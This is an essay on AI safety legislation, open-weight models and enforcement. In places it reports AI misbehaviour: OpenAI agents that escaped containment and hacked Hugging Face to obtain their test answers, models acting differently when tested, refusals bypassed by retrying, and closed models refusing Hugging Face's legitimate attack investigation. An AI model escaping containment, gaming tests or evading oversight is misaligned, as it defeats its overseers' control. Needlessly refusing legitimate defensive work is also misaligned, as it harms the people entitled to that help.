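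A capability test would deal with that company directly by measuring what its model can do. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have introduced a bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. Whitesides's office explains in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest labs' most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. A Senate bill (text on congress.wiki) would arrange blind evaluations and classified assessments by outsiders to help Congress judge whether a system could become superintelligent or escape human oversight.

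These tests measure what people actually worry about, but they are expensive and can't be run until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training. If every developer had to run the tests to find out whether the law applies, small developers would in effect lose their exemption. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A cheap measure of size is therefore still useful for deciding which models to test.

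### Would a definition ban the wrong systems?

A ban on superintelligence also depends on a capability test, because the law has to say which systems count. Ball expects such a law to outlaw a system that could solve mathematics, do a century of science in five or ten years, reason about law and write code better than any person, and speed up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks that worry Tegmark.

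By the end of 2026, the mathematical part of this scenario looked much less hypothetical. Ball had told 80,000 Hours that AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, without a new kind of architecture. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, though it has not solved all of mathematics. A 2025 law that defined superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that had defeated the best mathematicians would have banned a system because it produced a harmless proof.

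His guess about safety has been less accurate, given the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. This was far from a takeover, but a general system that is good at one kind of hard problem tends to be good at others, including breaking into computers. A system that produces a harmless proof could therefore still be dangerous.

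Tegmark thinks that critics ask for a definition too early. He said people agreed that they wanted a law against child pornography before experts settled the age limit or the meaning of "pornography". He also pointed to *A Definition of AGI*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and others, which scores models against human abilities. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. A law could use such a score, but 100% means roughly human-level ability, and a ban at that point would cover much of what Tegmark calls useful tools.

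### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar defined the systems their bill would cover more narrowly in the bill itself than in the summary released with their first announcement. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the bill, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

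The change from "match" to "beat" matters because the first version would have covered a model that only equals an average office worker at a broad range of tasks. The second version still leaves a court to decide what counts as a domain and how many domains make "most". Ball's imagined system excels at mathematics, science, law and programming, but may be unable to cook or comfort a child.

The court might never get that far, because the Act also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and Reason notes that having just one makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,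 Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

The Act would ban Ball's system because it speeds up AI research, regardless of its other merits. It would also ban the existing models that Reason had in mind, which the sponsors say are hacking into computers and automating research to build smarter AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Almost any model that can write a convincing scam email is also capable of deception.

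The penalties make this vagueness more dangerous. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who keeps training a model despite suspecting that it could learn to deceive people might therefore be at risk of prosecution.

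The Act also sets a compute threshold for a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, which would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Developers would then need a charter from the department, as well as its approval before releasing a system to the public. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations. A training run of that size costs about $14 million at the rental price used earlier. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, though it was more than two years old when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the pause would reach well beyond the companies whose recent models prompted it.

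So Ball correctly predicted how such a law would turn out, at least for this bill. The sponsors could fix some of the faults by redrafting. They could delete "could lead to", require a demonstrated level of skill, and raise the threshold for the pause. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. But when an interviewer asked how that would work, he referred to the larger Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

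A more careful definition would not remove the whole disagreement, because Tegmark thinks automated AI research is itself dangerous. He compares it to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Ball replied that every general-purpose technology helps to improve itself, as when people use iron to make better iron. Tegmark answered that people have always been part of that process and have kept it slow. A law could ban AI research with no human involved, but a company might comply by paying somebody to click "approve".

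### Naming the harm instead

Tegmark's licensing scheme avoids these definitions by naming forbidden outcomes, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and requiring the company to prove that its system won't cause them. He compares this to the licensing of nuclear reactors, where he says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building, and is then free to choose the design.

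Ball doubted the comparison with aviation. He said aviation regulators require manufacturers to make positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the turbines have a certain chemistry and meet a technical standard, rather than prove that the plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that does almost anything. Tegmark replied that regulators mainly want the overall figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure.

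An engineer can estimate that figure for a plane because planes have flown for a century and their parts fail in measurable ways. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Tegmark and three MIT students estimated that one popular plan for controlling it, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. If they are right, no company could pass his test with that plan, and the requirement would in effect ban superintelligence until somebody found a better plan. Tegmark would welcome that, but it would make his law as strict as the ban he signed, though easier to write.

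Someone would still have to decide which systems need a safety case, so that regulators don't spend months reviewing software like spam filters. Tegmark suggested requiring one for systems that "plausible experts think could cause harm". That standard is vaguer than a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and it would give small developers less assurance that the law doesn't apply to them.

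## Would safety rules suppress open models?

A law that exempts small developers can still hurt them if it leads a large developer to stop publishing its weights. Most start-ups never train a frontier model, and many adapt open-weight models instead, so a rule that binds only Meta or Alibaba may affect which models they can build on.

A safety rule could suppress open models without mentioning them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can see how customers use the model, ban some of them, repair faults and withdraw the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a company loses these powers over copies of the model once it publishes the weights. It therefore can't comply with a law that assumes it still has them.

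### Duties that require control

If a law required developers to be able to shut a model down, OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers. The publisher of an open-weight model could ask hosting sites to delete the file, but it could not switch off copies people already have. If the requirement covered every copy, nobody could lawfully publish weights. If it covered only the copies a developer controls, as SB 1047's shutdown clause did after amendments, open release would stay legal, but the requirement would not apply to a copy on a criminal's computer.

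Liability for modified versions affects open models less directly. Anyone can fine-tune an open model (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests. If a third person uses the modified model for fraud, a court has to decide who pays. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that negligence can include failing to prevent foreseeable crimes by other people. A developer could defend itself by showing that it had kept the ability to limit harm after release, but an open developer loses that ability when it publishes the model.

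An open developer also earns nothing from most uses of its model. Suppose every million queries cause $100 of expected damages. A closed developer can cover this by adding a hundredth of a cent to the price of each query. An open developer whose model answers 10 billion queries on other people's computers would face $1 million in expected damages, with no revenue from those queries to cover it.

A law could hold whoever modified the model responsible, rather than the original developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, that person takes over the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, which is far more than removing safeguards takes.

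A duty to prevent misuse would be technically difficult for developers of open models to meet. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

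Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evidence that this is more robust, but still calls the protections for open models immature. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the method on Evo 2, a biology model whose developers had filtered its data. The filtering sometimes failed when the model was tampered with, and the model may still have learned to predict how virulent a virus is. If a law required safeguards that survive modification, few capable open models could comply today.

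Licensing is the hardest duty for an open developer to meet. A regulator can approve a closed model on conditions and revoke the licence if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall an open model once the weights are released. It also has to consider every version that people could make from those weights. It could therefore approve a closed model and reject an equally capable open one whose users can remove its filters. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, expected licensing and liability for downstream harm to damage open developers disproportionately. American courts might limit a licensing scheme on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections.

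A transparency law causes much less trouble for open models. A developer can publish a safety plan whether or not it releases the model's weights, although if it does release them, it will hear about fewer incidents because it cannot see what happens with other people's copies.

### What open models are good for

Users can change an open model, whereas only the developer decides what a closed one may do. Howard wants open models largely because he fears what would happen if only a few companies had access to full models. Companies that download an open model also avoid the expense of training one. According to Kapoor and colleagues, training Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. This saving helps competition among companies that build AI products, but does little about the small number of chip suppliers.

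Outside researchers need the weights for much of their work on how models function internally and how safeguards fail. They can also repeat an old experiment on an open model, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety research.

An open model helped Hugging Face investigate an attack on the company in July 2026. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it explains that the leading closed models blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It ran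 the model on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen passwords in the log to another company.

Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. Their developers could give trusted defenders versions with fewer restrictions. The think tank ORF Middle East objects that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models most capable of hacking, and that nobody choosing those organisations can know whom attackers will target next. The attack also came from OpenAI's closed models, so keeping their weights secret did not prevent it.

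Later that month, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which makes a similar case for defenders and adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks had just accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The two companies' support for the letter fits badly with that charge, though signing a letter commits a company to very little.

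Anthropic did not sign. In a statement explaining its position, Amodei rejected a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

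### Regulating use instead of development

Howard prefers to regulate how AI is used, which would leave open models alone. He argues that a model only turns numbers into other numbers, so developing one harms nobody until somebody uses it. He also wants to protect the places where a model could do damage. If criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would rather secure every printer than restrict the world's computers.

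Rules on use work well for a hospital, which is easy to identify and can lose its licence, but badly for people who are already breaking the law. Kapoor and colleagues discuss people who use image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. The software can run on a phone, and the pictures can spread through anonymous or encrypted channels. The researchers thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, but they supported a crackdown on distributing versions specially adapted for this purpose, which would not restrict the original developer.

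Harm can also occur before a model has any customers. According to Fortune, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included one that the company had not released. No rule on medical or commercial use would have applied to it. Howard could reply that testing a model counts as use, since OpenAI had connected it to tools that let it act. That seems right, but a law on use would then have to cover experiments in the developer's own laboratory, and Howard wanted to keep the law out of development.

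### How much danger does a release add?

Opponents of open release emphasise that nobody can undo a mistaken release. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, writes that without much better governance, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". But a model adds little danger if it only provides information that any library already has. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what is already possible with closed models or older technology such as web search.

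"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a 2024 paper, sets out a method for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. The steps are to identify the attackers and their methods, assess the existing risk and defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies it reviews were incomplete by this standard. The paper's own analysis found a considerable marginal risk from non-consensual sexual images but a low one from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the same models.

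The finding about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better tools and on AI progress not greatly changing the balance. Both assumptions look shakier now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do such work, so the marginal risk comes largely from the low price and the larger number of people who can now attempt it.

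OpenAI did one of the most careful studies before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but the researchers had not fine-tuned those models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated the difference.

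*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare a new model systematically with what people already have. Such comparisons also have a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up. If ten releases each look nearly harmless but make an attack 5% more likely than it was before, the attack ends up 63% more likely.

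How much danger an open model adds also depends on what it is compared with. Weaker safeguards alone may make it more dangerous than a closed model of equal ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a stronger open model from Moonshot, did not refuse at all when British and American government testers asked it to develop attacks.

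### The gap in months

Open models trail closed ones, so the public learns what a capability can do before anyone can download a model that has it. Epoch AI and AISI measure the delay by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the best open one.

| Measured by | Date | Ability tested | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
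| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated company networks, including one that required a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the networks. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that any of the models could break into a well-protected company. In its own 2025 tests, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, but the table shows no clear trend because the two groups used different tests.

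Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones.

Even ten months is much shorter than the five years' warning that a compute threshold might give, because a small developer doesn't need to train a dangerous model if a large developer has published an equivalent. But forbidding one company to publish a model helps only until another company publishes a similar one.

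### Has a safety law stopped a release?

The EU AI Act imposes fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Many other frameworks don't distinguish between open and closed models, according to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

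The EU AI Act's exemption for open models does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute excludes Llama 3.1 405B, but not several newer and better open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. California's SB 53 does not distinguish between open and closed models, but it does not require developers to shut down copies, and its threshold is more than ten times any of those estimates.

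There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a major model's weights private because of an AI safety law. The closest case is Meta's July 2024 announcement that it would not release its next multimodal (image and text) Llama models in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but the obstacle was data-protection law rather than the AI Act, and it released the models elsewhere.

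Companies have held models back for reasons other than regulation. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for several weeks to run safety tests that no law required. Meta offered Muse Spark, its leading model of April 2026, only through its own servers. Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2025 that safety concerns would make Meta careful about what it published, though a closed model is also easier to charge for. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that the leading American labs keep even old models closed partly because they fear competitors will distill them.

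A company might not announce that it had dropped a release on legal advice, so there may be unreported cases. The laws in force are also too mild to test the sceptics' prediction about licensing or liability.

### Leaving open models to China

In 2026, critics of regulation increasingly argued that American limits would leave open models to Chinese developers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are already Chinese. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses widely use Chinese models and have no domestic alternative that can compete on price and performance.

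American safety law did not cause the success of Chinese open models. The committee attributes it to low cost, easy customisation, near-frontier performance, Chinese state support and capabilities extracted from American models. The Manhattan Institute adds that American companies publish open models irregularly, so other developers cannot plan around them. In July, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Amodei opposed it, partly because criminals would ignore it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October Washington had preferred narrower measures such as procurement bans.

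The argument is more convincing when applied to future licensing, but its strength depends on the model. If people can already download an equally capable Chinese model, refusing to let an American company publish its own prevents very little harm. It also leaves users with Chinese models, which are easier to hijack according to tests cited by the Manhattan Institute. If the American model would be the first open one that could help design a pandemic virus, refusal delays public access to that capability by the months it takes a Chinese company to catch up.

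Those months could become years if China also restricted such models, which is why Amodei says safety tests would have to be global. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to do so. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

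## Could enforcing safety rules lead to tyranny?

Howard defends open models as part of a larger argument that strict rules on developing AI could cause their own catastrophe by destroying free society.

### How safe models could make an unfree society

Howard first sets aside the possibility that AI soon stops improving. Licensing would then be unnecessary and might hand a few companies a valuable market, which he thinks people could live with. His argument is about the other possibility, that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history:

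1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use.
2. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore keep the model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with full access can do far more than the public. They can retrain the model for any purpose, study how it works inside, and use it to build a better one before anyone else.
4. Everyone who wants money or power then tries to get full access. They may spend the $100 million or so that a frontier model cost in 2023, steal the weights, or work their way to the top of the companies and agencies that control them.
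5. These groups become more powerful than any state. Howard thinks that only violence has ever undone such differences in power, and that with enough surveillance even violence might fail.

A regulator could avoid much of this by accepting some misuse, as regulators do with cars. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the white paper Howard attacked, proposed matching restrictions to the danger. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would face no extra restrictions. An assistant that could help design vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, could go on sale with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. Only a system that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture would stay off the market. Howard's worry would still apply to the most capable models, which are the most likely to face restrictions.

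Howard also argues that control is bound to fail because weights are easy to steal and copy. That fits badly with his fear of a small ruling group. If weights leak easily, hostile governments, criminals and anyone who finds them online will have full access, and only people who obey the law will go without. That would be bad, but closer to disorder than to tyranny. Better security would reduce the leaks but also leave full access with fewer people.

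A lead author of the white paper replied that it acknowledged each of Howard's major points. The published version does warn that licensing could centralise power and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse their control over AI development. Howard, who had studied pre-release drafts, wrote that he had not seen the problem of unequal access mentioned anywhere.

But the paper does little to solve the problem. It recommends countering centralisation with powers to stop companies abusing their dominance, and with government support for wide access to low-risk systems. Neither would give people the unrestricted models that Howard thinks they need to protect themselves. The paper mostly raises questions about abuse by governments, such as who should hold the authority and what should limit it. The author who replied to Howard agreed that the paper should have said more about centralisation.

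The same author recalls a seminar in which the paper's defenders asked Howard whether he would still release a system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than the right to vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. He may be right, but his answer doesn't address what to do if he is wrong. In his essay he advises waiting, because bad rules may be impossible to undo and "we have time". He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%, which looks far too low after the progress of the past three years.

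### Who may do the forbidden research?

The tyranny that Ball described to Shapira resembles the Middle Ages. A small number of people would control AI as "a tool of violence", without the legitimacy of an elected government. A middle class living off legal privileges would rank below them, followed by a large underclass with little practical say over their own lives. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate, but a group with sufficiently capable AI might need none of them. Ball thinks this outcome is very likely.

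Ball did not explain exactly how licensing would make tyranny more likely, but his objection to a ban on superintelligence suggests one way. He argues that somebody has to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, so a ban would have to exempt a specially approved group, which would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He suggests this group might be a global cartel of governments.

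A ban with no exemptions could avoid the monopoly. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, including those by governments and militaries. But researchers would then have to show that larger models are safe using only theory and small models, and if Ball is right that they can't, the ban would never end. Tegmark might accept that risk, since he would rather have safe superintelligence in 20 years than an uncontrolled version in three.

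Hotz wants to prevent a monopoly directly. In his debate with Leahy, he compared the danger to a "51 percent attack" on a cryptocurrency, in which somebody with most of the computing power can rewrite the record of payments. He would support a law barring any organisation from holding more than a fixed share of the world's compute, perhaps 20%. Leahy thought this sensible only if everyone had equally good software. He also believed more than a hundred organisations already had enough compute to do catastrophic damage if they found the right algorithm. Hotz's cap would need some enforcement too, because an official can't calculate one company's share without knowing how many chips everyone else has.

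### What enforcement would involve

Howard writes that bombing data centres and watching all the world's computers is "the only way" to get the compliance the white paper called for. Most proposals are much milder.

The least intrusive rules require the owners of large data centres to report them. Biden's executive order required this for any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, the theoretical peak of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SB 1047 would have made cloud companies identify customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Under such rules, officials learn about a few very large buyers of computing and almost nothing about ordinary people.

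The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after they are sold abroad. One method is to have the chip answer a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Cotton wanted to keep the chips out of China, so governments may build chip tracking even if they never pass an AI safety law.

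Chips could also record what they do. In a 2023 paper, Yo Shavit proposed that data-centre chips should occasionally store evidence of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, and the owner would have to provide training records that explained the evidence. Howard quotes Shavit's warning that full enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard concludes that the rules need such policing to work, but Shavit designed his system for large training runs. Shavit also co-wrote the white paper, and Howard thanks him for helping to strengthen the criticism of it.

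A stricter approach limits the hardware that people may own without supervision. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a limit of eight of the best 2024 chips. Later that year, researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would put any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would affect universities and small companies but not someone with a gaming computer.

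The draft would also forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. It would restrict research into more efficient training so that better methods don't defeat the limit. Officials would then have to decide what computer scientists may study and publish, which threatens a free society more than counting chips does.

The last resort is force. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. His point was that this risk should not deter states, though Howard describes it as a threat of nuclear war. The institute's draft treaty also allows force against states that refuse to comply.

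No AI safety law in force comes close to this. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act rely mainly on developers to calculate their own compute, with fines for those who break the rules. The white paper considered licensing, but it assumed that only a few developers could afford to build frontier models. If millions of people could, it said, it might be better to regulate how people use AI and to defend against dangerous uses. So Howard was wrong that the plan required watching every computer. His claim is more accurate about anyone who wants to stop superintelligence permanently, because they can't switch to regulating use once training becomes cheap.

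### Could a developer hide a training run?

For now, inspectors would have few places to check. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. The grid operator would know about it, and satellites could photograph the buildings. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Tegmark points out that he is not allowed to start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be, and few people think this rule has made America less free. The comparison is imperfect, because ordinary businesses have many uses for AI chips and almost none for plutonium.

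Howard replies that people could train a model together over the internet. In 2023, he noted, the world's gaming machines had more computing capacity than its AI machines, and the same type of chip does both jobs. Volunteers already lend their computers to Folding@home, which simulates proteins. Hotz's company was designing a training machine that would draw no more power than an electric car charger, so its owner could run it at home without arousing suspicion.

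Volunteers with gaming computers might have enough computing power to train a large language model, but connecting their machines would be difficult. If a gaming card did a tenth of the useful work of an H100, about 160,000 cards running day and night could reach 10^26 FLOP in six months. Folding@home attracted more volunteers than that in 2020, but its work splits into small jobs that different computers can do separately. Machines training a language model have to keep exchanging results. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so one copy would fill at least 34 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, all communicating over home internet connections.

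In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated a training run across three continents. Its model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/600 of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B. The participants used data-centre chips instead of gaming cards. Nobody seems to have trained a frontier model this way, so a developer would still struggle to hide a frontier-scale run.

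However, more efficient training creates the same dilemma for enforcement as for compute thresholds. Yudkowsky accepted this in *Time* and wanted the legal ceiling lowered over the years. Inspectors would start with a few dozen data centres but later have to visit universities and small companies, and perhaps eventually homes. Howard's prediction of universal surveillance is therefore unconvincing for the next few years but plausible for a ban that lasts decades. A ban that ends when somebody solves the control problem would avoid such surveillance only if the solution came soon enough.

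### If anyone could destroy the world

Leahy gave Hotz an extreme version of this problem, in which anyone could build a device out of kitchen tools that would destroy the universe. Hotz answered that everyone would be dead whatever they did. He thought only an unbelievable tyranny could stop people from building it, and he would rather die than live under one. Leahy doubted that it would take a tyranny, because he thinks people cooperate much better than Hotz believes.

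The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this kind of case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them from common materials instead of enriched uranium or plutonium.

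Bostrom thinks a civilisation could survive a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, only by changing how it governs itself. At present, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably stop states from doing them. People's motives also vary so much that somebody would use the technology destructively. One remedy he describes is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He recognises that such a system could entrench a despot, and he does not conclude that humanity should build it.

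If cheap superintelligence is a black ball, giving everyone full access to AI, as Howard wants, ends in disaster, but preventing that disaster would eventually require the surveillance he fears. Someone who worries about both outcomes therefore has a reason to restrict training while it still needs large data centres, and to use the time to work on defences or the control problem. Waiting until anyone can build such a system would leave mass surveillance and disaster as the only options.

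In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long a tyranny could last. He argues that past totalitarian regimes weakened partly because leaders like Stalin and Mao died and less committed ones replaced them. People living under those regimes could also see that other countries were richer and freer. A totalitarian world government would have no such countries outside it, and new technology could help its leaders detect opponents or live longer.

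Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. He also warned that fear of other catastrophes could push people towards world government.

These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning helps separate safer forms of enforcement from more dangerous ones. Under a treaty that has rival powers inspect each other's data centres, countries stay independent and can still expose each other's abuses. Ball's global cartel, with the only superintelligence, would be much closer to what Caplan feared.

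### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to force Anthropic, an AI company, to change its rules. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company's terms for the military ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

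The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that at a meeting on February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems, and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

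The department had a reasonable complaint. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the supplier of a critical AI system should not keep control over lawful military uses. Ball partly agrees. In *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that companies should probably not impose policy on the military through contracts, but he thinks the department should simply have cancelled the contract. Hegseth had also said he would bar every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, which Ball calls an intention to commit "corporate murder".

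The courts have disagreed about the case. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation made under another law. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November.

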